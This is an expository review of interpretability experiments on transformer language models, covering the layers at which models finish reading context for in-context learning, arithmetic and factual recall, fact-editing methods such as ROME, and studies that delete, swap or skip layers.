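Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained five sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate between English and French. They labeled the sentences only "Q:" and "A:" so that the labels wouldn't reveal the task, though some prompts also included an instruction to translate. From layer $\ell$ upward, they prevented the new sentence and its translation from attending to the examples, and then measured the translation's overlap with a reference translation (the BLEU score).

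The cut works by adding a term $m_j$ to the score that each head computes for position $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + m_j\right), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if position } j \text{ is cut off} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero. Because the weights must still add up to one, the remaining positions share the weight that the cut-off position had. In the earlier example, a head gives "Merkel" a weight of 0.7, "tongue" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. Cutting off "Merkel" raises "tongue" to 0.67 and everything else to 0.33. The head now adds more than three times as much from these positions as before, although their states haven't changed.

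After a swap, later positions can still read the swapped state, so the test covers only what differs between the two prompts. A cut removes everything the position could have supplied, including what the prompts share. A cut can also block just one later position from reading, while a swapped state affects every later position that reads it. Skipping the attention part of a layer differs from both because attention then adds nothing to the state, not even what a head would have read from the current position.

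In all the models, BLEU scores were near zero when the cut began in the lowest layers. As the cut began later, scores rose steeply, sometimes by more than 20 points, and levelled off well before the last layer. Sia and colleagues put this plateau at about layers 13 to 15 in Llama 7B, 15 to 20 in BLOOM 3B and 25 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. Llama and GPT-Neo both have 32 layers, so Llama needs the examples for less than half of its depth and GPT-Neo for more than three quarters. The Llama figure is rough, since a separate comparison gives about layer 14 for translation into English and about 18 for translation into French. The number of examples had little effect on where the plateau began in GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

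To test whether the plateau occurs because the models stop reading all of their input there, Sia and colleagues cut off the whole prompt, including the sentence to be translated, and left only the generated words readable. All the models needed the input for many more layers than they needed the examples. GPT-Neo and Llama never matched their normal performance, however late the cut began. Llama had therefore read which task to perform by about the middle of its layers, but it was still reading the sentence to be translated.

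This makes sense for translation, where the task stays the same for every output word but the relevant part of the source sentence changes. At the current position, the model probably has to compute what it has already translated before it can look up what comes next, so the lookup happens in later layers. The layer by which a model has read what it needs therefore depends on which information it needs, even within a single prompt.

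The published version of the study, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, added newer models. In Llama 3.1-8B, performance reached a plateau at about layer 16 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English. The basic model and the one trained to follow instructions showed no noticeable difference. When the researchers cut off access to the source sentence, performance began to recover much later and often reached its plateau only a few layers from the top. They found a similar pattern for writing programs, with a plateau at layer 19 in the smaller StarCoder2 model and at layers 20 to 23 in the larger one. Llama 2, which writes programs poorly, improved only gradually. Sia and colleagues say that size and architecture don't account for the differences between models, and they offer no other explanation.

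Cutting off all the examples at once is important because, if several carry the same information, changing one may have no effect even while the model is still reading them all. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports that replacing the state at one position never transferred a task between prompts in Llama-3.2-3B at any of the 28 layers, although a classifier could identify the task from those same states with 100% accuracy. A researcher who tested only that position could conclude that the model had finished reading at a much earlier layer than it had.

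### Does the model gather first and process later?

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that a model works in two stages, first gathering information from the earlier words and then processing it at the current position. Sia and colleagues divide in-context learning into three phases. In the lowest layers, the examples have not yet had any useful effect; in the middle layers, the model identifies the task; and above those, it no longer needs the examples.

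Disturbing the earlier positions shows only by which layer the model has finished reading from them. It can't show whether the layers above do any processing, because a model whose top ten layers added nothing would give the same result. Testing that requires disturbing the current position. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) reports evidence of such processing in five recent models, where skipping a deep layer for generated tokens changed the predictions at least five times as much as skipping it for prompt tokens.

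The claim about gathering also had an exception from the start. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention in all layers from $k$ upward and kept only the feed-forward parts. For the capitals, SQuAD and the summaries, this had about the same effect as shuffling the earlier states. For arithmetic, it reduced Llemma to chance in all cases. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model may have to use attention in every layer.

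The paper's own noise results make this explanation doubtful. Llemma solved sums about as well as usual when noise replaced the earlier states in the top 10% of its layers, so it no longer needed information from those states there. Skipping attention in the same layers still ruined the answers. The damage must have come from losing something other than access to the other numbers, perhaps something attention contributes from the current position itself or a constant that the layers above depend on.

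Later work on other models supports this doubt. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on additions with a three-digit result, which this model can write as a single token. Yan paired prompts with different sums and replaced one prompt's states with the other's, either at the last position or at all the other positions. At every layer up to 16, replacing the last position never transferred the other prompt's answer, while replacing all the others transferred it about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, the results reversed completely. Yan also set the attention outputs to zero from a chosen layer upward. Starting at layer 17 destroyed the answers, but at least 99.9% of the previously correct answers survived when the zeroing started at layer 18.

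Arithmetic therefore doesn't inherently require attention throughout the stack. But the two experiments differ in several ways. Llama-3-8B solves about 99% of Yan's problems, while Llemma got one in five of the easier sums wrong even without intervention. Yan's test also covers only one model, one operation and one-token answers. The boundary is one layer lower in the paper's text than in its tabulated results, so its exact position is uncertain by a layer.

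In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had already studied how little the same model, Llama-3-8B, needs to read from earlier words. Their main task was sums such as "42 + 20 + 15", with numbers up to 100. To keep the numbers from influencing one another in the lower layers, they first replaced each position's state after layer $k$ with an average over many prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The new state at "20" still reflected that the token was a 20 and the second term of a sum, but it no longer reflected the 42. The model kept nearly all its accuracy when they did this after any of the first 15 layers, but lost it abruptly when they did it after the 16th.

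They then restricted attention in the layers above. Every position except the last could attend only to itself and to a special token at the start of the text. The last position could also attend to the others for a few layers, after which the same restriction applied to it. With all these restrictions together, the model needed only two layers of access to the other positions, the 16th and 17th, to answer correctly 99.5% of the sums it could normally solve. Mamidanna and colleagues also removed the last position's attention to the other words in one layer at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact. Accuracy fell sharply on every type of problem when they did this in the 16th layer, and on all but two types when they did it in the 17th. Yan's tests found that information moved to the last position in nearly the same layers.

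Within those two layers, only a few heads mattered. The researchers could remove 59 of the 64 and keep 95.5% accuracy. Three of the important heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers.

The current position kept computing after the last necessary read. When Mamidanna and colleagues converted its intermediate states directly into predictions, the right answer began to appear reliably among the top three candidates only around layer 24, several layers later. This fits the second stage that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz proposed. But the results don't fit a model that starts by gathering information from other positions, because almost half of the layers pass before any number needs to affect another position. For these sums, it is more accurate to say that each position processes its own token, then the current position reads the others in a short burst and continues computing.

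The first of these steps is necessary even though it involves no exchange of numbers. When Mamidanna and colleagues skipped the lower layers by copying the original embeddings past them, the model solved nothing. It also solved nothing when they averaged over random text or let each token see only itself and the start token. The lower layers apparently have to establish that the prompt is a sum. Freezing an early state also removes this general processing, so a failed freezing test doesn't show that the position still had to receive information about the particular problem.

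The special token at the start matters for a different reason. Heads often put most of their weight there, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking it did severe harm. Since the weights have to add up to one, a head that can't use the start token must shift that weight to other positions and add their contents to the state. Yan's method avoids this by setting the head's output to zero, so the head adds nothing. This may be why Yan could remove attention entirely from layer 18 on, including attention to the start token, while blocking only the start token can do so much harm. Two experiments described as removing attention may therefore give opposite results.

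### Where the short burst is not enough

In *All for One*, two layers of reading by the last position are enough for some problems but not for others that end in the same calculation. The restricted Llama-3-8B could complete "The sum of 3 and 4 is" perfectly. On word problems such as "John has 3 cookies. Jane has 4 cookies. Together they have", it solved only 0.5% of those the full model got right, and on addition in a line of Python only 0.1%. The full model solves nearly all of both. In these prompts, words other than the numbers determine the operation, and two layers evidently don't give the last position everything it needs. Either the earlier words must first read one another or the last position must read them in more layers, but the test doesn't show which.

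Results also varied between models. In the older Pythia and GPT-J models, Mamidanna and colleagues had to allow seven or eight layers of reading, starting at about the tenth layer, and even then recovered less than two thirds of the correct additions. They didn't test models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split a number into separate digits and would have to combine them somewhere before using the number.

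*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes in-context learning in Gemma-2 2B as two steps. The examples first take in information from their context, and the model then combines them. The first step mattered more in some tasks than in others, and the study suggests that its importance may grow when examples are ambiguous. This makes sense because other examples can clarify an ambiguous one, which would require the examples to exchange information before the current position reads them.

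On exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark, *KVComm* (2025) found that the state at the last token mattered most in the later layers of both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. This agrees with the general direction of the other results but doesn't show at which layer the earlier words stop mattering.

When a model writes a longer answer, it can read the whole prompt again for each new token, because the computation for each token starts at the first layer. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines how a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Patching showed that nothing above layer 18 used the length information stored at the token that names the unit of length. Three heads in layer 18 read that token from later positions, and their combined contribution was greatest just before the sentence reached its target length. The model had therefore finished reading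 the length by layer 18 for each word it wrote, but it read the length again for the next word.

*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) tests whether a model can generate text without access to the prompt in its upper layers. It removes the prompt's keys and values from those layers, except for an optional start token, while the generated tokens still pass through the whole model. According to *RidgeFill* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could read the prompt only in the lower 75% of its layers averaged 51.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.4 normally. The researchers had fine-tuned that model to work this way, so the result shows that a model can learn to finish reading the prompt by layer 24, but doesn't show whether the original model already did.

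Above that point, the fine-tuned model's layers could work without attending to the prompt, but they still had to attend to the words the model had just generated. In a further test, the researchers also stopped generated tokens from attending to one another in the upper layers, so that each could use only its own state and, optionally, the start token. Performance dropped, and attention among the generated tokens mattered more when fewer of the lower layers could read the prompt.

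## Which layers does a model need to recall a single fact?

The tests on earlier words froze or replaced many positions at once, so they can't show how much processing any one name needs. Hochman and colleagues intervened only on the name. They used CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts that Meng and colleagues compiled for testing edits to language models. They selected 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token. For each prompt, they looked for a short list of layers that could process the name well enough for the rest of the model to answer. They number layers from zero, so their layer 9 is the tenth.

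### The search on the Merkel prompt

The researchers first look for the sufficient layer. They freeze the "Angela Merkel" states at the embedding, then at layer 0, layer 1 and so on, until the model answers "German". If they freeze too low, the model produces a generic word such as "The". On this prompt the sufficient layer is layer 9, so no layer above it has to process the name.

The name may be able to skip some of the remaining ten layers. To test this, the researchers insert the name's embedding into a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with states from the Gates prompt. They count a skip as successful only if the model answers "German" both when the layers above run normally and when they freeze the name at layer 9.

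A jump to layer 5 fails, and the model answers "English". A jump to layer 4 succeeds, so layer 4 can work on the raw embedding and this answer doesn't need layers 0 to 3. From layer 4's output, the highest successful jump is to layer 8, so layers 5, 6 and 7 aren't needed either. The search stops at layer 9, or sooner if freezing the output of the newest layer on the list preserves the answer. The result is [4, 8] if freezing layer 8's output is enough, and [4, 8, 9] if it isn't. Hochman and colleagues call this list a minimal path, meaning that removing any layer from it changes the answer. A shorter list of other layers may exist.

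### How many layers the paths use

The sufficient layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as high as 15 or 20. The paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. Almost all had more than two steps, so a single layer was rarely enough.

The paper's title calls factual retrieval "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen much better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skip at least one layer, and the average path skips 2.0. In Llama, only 33.1% skip any, and the average is 0.7. The other two thirds of Llama's paths use every layer from the bottom of the stack to the sufficient layer, so for most facts in Llama, the search adds little to the freezing test's finding that the first five or six layers are enough.

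Hochman and colleagues then dropped the requirement that a path end by the sufficient layer, so that jumps could land on any layer. This produced a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Average | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps, with embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
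| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Because layer numbering starts at zero and the embedding counts as a step, a path's length should equal the number of its last layer plus 2, minus the number of layers it skips. This formula works for the first three columns, but for Qwen's alternative paths it gives 9.66 instead of the reported 10.47, so one of those averages must have been counted differently.

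The alternative paths show that layers well above the usual range can do the processing needed to recall a fact, even when the name has bypassed many of the lower layers. The researchers also joined the beginning of a main path to the end of an alternative one. For 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, at least one such combination worked. Sometimes one layer in the main path replaced several in the alternative, or the other way round, so the layers in the two paths don't correspond one to one.

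*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) gave earlier evidence of this kind of redundancy at a much smaller scale. It describes "degenerate" neurons, separate sets of neurons that store the same fact. The paper searched for pairs that significantly lowered the probability of the answer when suppressed together.

Path length is not a reliable measure of how difficult a fact is. Some kinds of fact seemed to need longer paths than others. For example, naming a continent sometimes took fewer layers than naming a company's headquarters. But the ranking of facts by path length differed between the two models, and between main and alternative paths.

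### Why the thresholds are so low

When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze all the earlier words in questions about capitals, accuracy returned to normal only at about layer 15, roughly three times as high as Llama's average sufficient layer.

Part of the gap comes from how the two studies combine results across prompts. One measures accuracy over a whole set of questions, which returns to normal only when nearly all the facts are ready, including those that become ready last. Hochman and colleagues average the thresholds of individual facts. If nine facts in ten had a threshold at layer 4 and the tenth at layer 15, the average would be 5.1, but accuracy wouldn't fully recover until layer 15. Their data also have a long tail of facts with late thresholds.

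The choice of which positions to freeze also matters. In "What is the capital of Italy?", the question mark comes after the country, so freezing every position before the current one also freezes the question mark, perhaps before enough information from earlier words has reached it. If only the name is frozen, processing continues normally at any words after it. The Merkel prompt has no such words to freeze, because only "is" follows the name, and that is the current position, which neither study froze. CounterFact also contains prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with several words between the name and the answer. Freezing every earlier position also affects the words that state the question, and the current position may still need more processed information from them.

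Finally, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used older models. We can't tell how much each of these causes contributes without running both tests on the same model and the same prompts.

### What later words still read from the name

The term "sufficient layer" suggests that the state at that layer contains everything the rest of the model needs. Hochman and colleagues tested this with four further replacements. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer.

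| States at the name | Llama, main | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal path, then Gates states above its end | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Gates states, then the path's final state above its end | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Final state in path layers and above, Gates states in skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
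| Final state in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The first row shows that the answer almost always depends on information that later words read from the name at layers above the end of the path. This agrees with the results for the questions about capitals, where replacing Italy with France still changed the answer several layers past the point where freezing stopped hurting it.

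In the second row, later words can use only the final state. Llama then fails on 44.5% of its main paths and Qwen on 56.05%, even though freezing at the same layer preserved the answer every time. Freezing left the layers below untouched, so later words could still read Merkel's earlier states. The sufficient layer is therefore where processing of the name can stop, but the state at that layer is often not enough by itself.

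The failures in the second row could occur because later words need information that only the intermediate states contain, or because the Gates states in the lower layers interfere with the processing of those words. The test in the last row removes the Gates states completely, yet the failure rate falls only to 37% in Llama and rises to 62.65% in Qwen, so interference can't be the whole explanation. But this test also puts a highly processed state into the lowest layers, where attention heads normally read something close to the embedding, and that could itself cause failures.

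In another test, which avoids this problem, the researchers gave one layer on the path Gates states as input, so that any later word reading from the name in that layer would get information about Gates. They then restored the layer's output at the name so the path could continue normally. If the model still gives the same answer, the layer only had to transform the name's state; otherwise, later words had to read from the name in that layer.

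In Llama, 50.1% of main paths contained at least one layer where later words had to take information from the name. These paths averaged 7.4 steps, versus 4.4 for the others. The share was 63.8% in Qwen. Among alternative paths, the share was above 80% in both models. This is direct evidence that recalling a fact often involves other positions while the model is still processing the name.

In about 15% of all paths, later words had to attend to the name in layer 0, where only its embedding is available. Hochman and colleagues find this surprising because the name's state can't contain the answer yet. Perhaps the model copies the name's identity to later words and recalls part of the fact there. If so, a path computed only at the name leaves out part of the recall.

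The researchers also tested whether the model first identifies the entity and then retrieves the fact. They inserted states from each path into a prompt that normally makes the model name and describe an entity. The full name appeared for only 12.9% of main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Recalling the fact therefore doesn't seem to require an explicit name, although a state could identify Merkel in a form that this prompt doesn't reveal.

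### Filling the skipped layers with something else

The Gates states that fill the skipped layers can supply a competing answer, as the failed jump to layer 5 showed, and this might affect which paths the search finds. Hochman and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a neutral filler, the name's own frozen state from the preceding part of the path.

Path lengths barely changed. Main paths averaged 5.88 steps in Llama and 7.92 in Qwen, while alternative paths averaged 8.99 in Llama and 10.69 in Qwen. But the alternative paths ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Layers 27 to 30 each appeared in 9–15% of Llama's alternative paths, up from 1–3%. Qwen's penultimate layer appeared in 22% of its alternative paths.

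Llama's shift of 3.8 layers, about 12% of its depth, came entirely from changing what the researchers put into the layers they were trying to skip. The average end of an alternative path therefore depends partly on the test. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the Gates states force the model to compute the answer early enough to override the conflicting information, and that the search delays the computation when there is no conflict. The search always takes the longest jump that works, so anything that makes long jumps easier will move its paths upward.

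The main paths also ended at nearly the same layers as before, 4.65 and 8.02, but this doesn't independently confirm their depth, because in both versions the freezing test sets the upper limit and never uses Gates states.

The paper concludes that the depth of the computation is sensitive to the filler, and the evidence for this is good. It also concludes that the amount of computation is "an intrinsic property of the task", which goes too far. Path length is stable when the filler changes, but it depends on which path the search finds. For the same facts in the same model, the main paths take about six steps and the alternatives about nine.

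### What the search can miss

The search takes the longest successful jump at each step, even if a shorter jump would have led to a shorter path overall. It doesn't try all combinations of layers, so Hochman and colleagues regard the redundancy they found as a lower bound.

The search also doesn't guarantee that every layer on a path is necessary. Suppose it finds [2, 5, 8]. It must have tried jumping straight to layer 5 and failed, but layers 6 and 7 were still running normally then. It never tested [5, 8], which bypasses those two layers. That path could work if layer 6 or 7 was causing the failure, although we'd normally expect removing more layers to make a failure worse. Removing each layer from the finished path in turn and rerunning the model would show whether that layer is necessary.

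The thresholds may also be too low, because the sufficient layer is defined as the *earliest* one that works. Suppose a fact becomes available at layer 9, but freezing at the embedding or at any of the nine layers below has a 3% chance each of producing the right word anyway. If those chances were independent, the search would give too low a layer for 26% of such facts ($1 - 0.97^{10}$). Neighbouring states are similar, so the real chances wouldn't be independent, but these chance successes would still always make the threshold too low, never too high. A stricter threshold would be the lowest layer at which freezing works and also works at every higher layer.

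The results cover only facts that the models got right and that have single-token answers. A test counted as a success if the right answer stayed the most probable, however far its probability fell.

The biggest doubt is whether the model uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run. They work when researchers force the name through them, but Hochman and colleagues say that they could be degenerate remnants of training. The evidence that the model can recall most of these facts in several ways is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it normally does.

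### Facts in the middle feed-forward parts

The best-known earlier account of where models store facts comes from Meng and colleagues, who traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state to its value from the run without noise recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 on the name's last token. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

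The peak doesn't mean that layer 15 produces the fact. A state restored at a much lower layer still needs processing, and one restored at a much higher layer may come after the model has already passed information to later words. To test the role of this processing, the researchers restored a clean state while holding the feed-forward parts above it at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the model needs the feed-forward parts in between to recall the fact.

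From this they proposed that the feed-forward parts of a range of middle layers recall properties of the subject and add up their outputs, and that attention then copies the result to the last position. Studies of newer models have found a similar pattern. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two important sites in every language model it tested: the early layers at the name and the middle to late layers at the last positions.

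Hochman and colleagues' results rule out a simple version of the view that facts are stored in specific feed-forward layers, in which one layer retrieves each fact. They present the results as evidence against the view itself, but Meng and colleagues had already proposed that several layers contribute, and had conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any given fact. The new experiments also replace whole layers, including attention, so they can't show which part of a layer retrieves a fact. Their results are therefore compatible with the claim that the feed-forward parts supply the facts.

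### Why editing can work in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues supported their account by changing facts. Their method, ROME, edits the last weight matrix $W$ in one layer's feed-forward part. This matrix turns an input vector $k$ into the output $Wk$, which the layer adds to the state. ROME takes the input that the name typically produces, $k_*$, and searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces $W$ with

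$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the matrix's inputs on ordinary text, and using it keeps the effect on other inputs small. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the layer now adds the chosen vector whenever the name appears.

ROME works very well, but its success is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it seems. ROME optimizes $v_*$ for its effect on the final answer, so it only needs a layer where a suitable vector can change that answer. The old fact may come from a different layer.

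Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing on each of 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. If both methods find where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing gives the largest effect. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

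Tracing may have added little in the ROME tests because the choice of layer already explained 94.7% of the variation. Much of that figure probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, and no later layer uses what the last layer adds at the name. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in these tests. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with fine-tuning on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to recover the right answer from a noisy name.

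Their explanation is that information accumulates over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works by changing the name's state at a stage that recall has to pass through, wherever the knowledge comes from. They didn't edit any models, so this is a hypothesis. A direct test would compare edits in layers on a fact's path with edits in layers that the path skips. Even skipped layers might be editable, since in an ordinary run every layer still adds to the state that later layers use.

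Successful editing can be a poor guide to location outside factual recall too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, the heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones worked much better than random heads, but random heads often worked just as well when the researchers optimized the intervention. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. Since any of these five heads was enough, success with one of them can't show that the behaviour is located there.

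*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) suggests that the best layer for editing depends mostly on the model. Datta and colleagues edited facts at different layers of GPT-2 XL, Llama2-7B and Gemma3-12B, and compared the best fixed layer with the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, the fixed layer succeeded at least 98.7% of the time in all three models, compared with 100% for the individually chosen layers. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where the fixed layer scored 0.85 in Gemma and the individually chosen layers scored 0.93. Choosing the layer by causal tracing scored only 0.68 there, though they found tracing better than picking layers at random.

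Tracing can identify a generally good region for editing without predicting the best layer for a particular fact, so tracing and editing results can agree on average despite the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such an agreement. Both tracing and editing favoured the early-to-middle feed-forward parts at the name's last token, in models that fill in masked words and in the ordinary language models they were paired with. Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moves from layer 8 in the basic model to layer 14 in the version trained to follow instructions. A layer chosen for one version may therefore not suit another.

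In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the location of an edit does matter if the edit has to do more than change the immediate answer. They taught three models false facts about which sports athletes play. One set of edits changed components selected by causal tracing for their effect on the output. Another changed only the feed-forward parts of layers where a classifier became much better at reading the athlete's sport from the model's internal state. They then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the components chosen by tracing recovered as much as 63% of the facts they were supposed to have lost, compared with about 20% for models edited in the layers chosen using the classifier.

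The edits in those layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. After edits guided by tracing, a classifier could still identify the athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so the model seems to have kept the fact and changed only how it used the fact to answer. The retraining result comes from one group of edits to facts about athletes. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned the old facts, wherever Guo and colleagues made the edits, so retraining couldn't show which location was better.

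## Do later layers build on what earlier layers computed?

Every layer receives a state that already contains the updates from all the layers below it, but it may not need them. Many of the paths that Hochman and colleagues found for recalling a fact bypassed several layers, and the model still gave the right answer. Each layer may compute much the same update whether or not the layers just below it have run. The model would then only add up separate contributions, and extra layers wouldn't let it carry out longer chains of computation. Alternatively, a layer may use an earlier layer's result to compute something it otherwise couldn't.

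In the small network from earlier, layer 1 adds twice its input and layer 2 adds its input. If the network's input is 1, layer 2 adds 3 when layer 1 has run and 1 when it hasn't, so layer 2's update depends heavily on layer 1. Researchers have looked for this kind of dependence in real models by deleting, reordering and skipping layers, and by exchanging layers between models.

### Deleting and reordering layers

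Early evidence seemed to suggest that layers work independently. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Accuracy collapsed in every model when the first layer was changed, and in some models when the last two were swapped. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping two of them did less harm than removing one.

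Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on these and other measurements. The first layers join tokens into words and names, the next build up features of the text, later layers turn those features into candidates for the next token, and the last suppress whatever is no longer useful. Sun, Pickett and colleagues ran similar tests in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, also from 2024. According to Csordás and colleagues, studies of this kind all found mathematics to be the one notable exception to the robustness.

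A harmless swap is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Write $g_1(h)$ and $g_2(h)$ for the updates that two neighbouring layers compute from an input $h$. In the normal order they produce $h + g_1(h) + g_2(h + g_1(h))$, and in the opposite order $h + g_2(h) + g_1(h + g_2(h))$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\big[g_2(h + g_1(h)) - g_2(h)\big] - \big[g_1(h + g_2(h)) - g_1(h)\big]$$

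The first bracket is the change that layer 1 causes in layer 2's update, and the second is the change that layer 2 would cause in layer 1's update if it came first. Swapping the layers has no effect if the brackets are equal, even if neither is zero. In the small network, the normal order turns 1 into 3 and then 6, while the opposite order turns it into 2 and then 6. Both brackets equal 2, so the result is the same even though each layer's update depends heavily on the other layer. The brackets are unlikely to cancel exactly in a real model, but a small effect from swapping two layers still doesn't show that either bracket is small.

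### How skipping one layer changes the layers above it

Deletion studies mostly measure the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues also measured what happens in between. They run a prompt normally and store every state, then run it again with an identity skip of layer $s$, and compare each later layer's update in the two runs. If $u_i^{\ell}$ is the update of layer $\ell$ at position $i$ in the normal run and $\bar u_i^{\ell}$ is the same update after the skip, the relative change is

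$$D_i(s,\ell) = \frac{\lVert u_i^{\ell} - \bar u_i^{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert u_i^{\ell} \rVert}, \qquad \ell > s$$

A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ adds the same update it would have added without the skip. In the small network, skipping layer 1 lowers layer 2's update from 3 to 1, a relative change of 2/3. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues report the largest value over all positions and prompts.

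The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, though it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore affect the prediction mainly through what each one adds to the final state, and much less through their effect on the layers after them.

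A second version of the test separates a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on later ones. The researchers pick a position, skip the layer only up to that point, and measure the changes only after it. Any effect must then travel through attention in some higher layer. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. This fits the results of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who could often freeze the earlier words from about the middle of the stack upward without lowering the model's score.

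Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the prediction for the current token. Several other measurements change at about the same depth. The updates become shorter relative to the state, except in the last few layers. They also begin to point in roughly the same direction as the state, which strengthens what it already contains, whereas many updates in the first half point partly against it. Predictions made directly from the intermediate states also start to approach the final prediction around the middle of the model.

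The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results, as did a version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. Qwen3 8B and 14B showed a weaker form of the pattern. In Qwen3 32B, however, the lower layers built very little on one another's results from earlier tokens, and information from those tokens began to matter only around layer 40 of 64. From that point on, nearly all the earlier computation seemed important. Skipping the late layers still had little effect on later tokens, but much of the building on earlier results happened in the second half of the model, where the Llama models did very little of it.

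Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a late layer might be useful only occasionally, when a problem requires a long computation. If even the largest change is small, late layers had little influence at any position in the ten problems tested. A large maximum in the first half of the network is less informative, because a single unusual token can produce it, perhaps one where the later layer normally adds very little, so any change looks large in proportion. Ten problems is also a very small sample. Adding more can only raise the maximum, and the ten may not include the kind on which late layers do build on one another.

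The test also can't distinguish a later layer that doesn't use an update from an update that is too small to matter. If an update is a twentieth as long as the state it is added to, removing it changes the next layer's input by only about 5%. Updates in the second half of the network are shorter relative to the state, so removing them should affect later layers less, even if those layers respond to their input in the usual way.

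### Propagated and direct effects

When a skipped layer changes the update of a layer far above it, the change may have passed through many layers in between. This is a propagated effect. Csordás and colleagues measure direct effects with the version of their test described earlier, which removes layer $s$'s update from the stored input of one later layer at a time and recomputes only that layer:

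$$\hat u^{\ell} = g^{\ell}\!\left(h^{\ell-1} - u^{s}\right)$$

The formula in their paper subtracts a whole earlier state, but the text describes removing only the layer's contribution. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat the test in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, using a formula that removes only the layer's contribution.

Adding a third layer to the small network shows the difference. Like layer 2, the new layer doubles the state by adding its input to it, so the state goes from 1 to 3, 6 and then 12.

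| | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 3 | 6 |
| Layer 1 skipped, and the change spreads | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 1's update removed from one input at a time | 1 | 4 |

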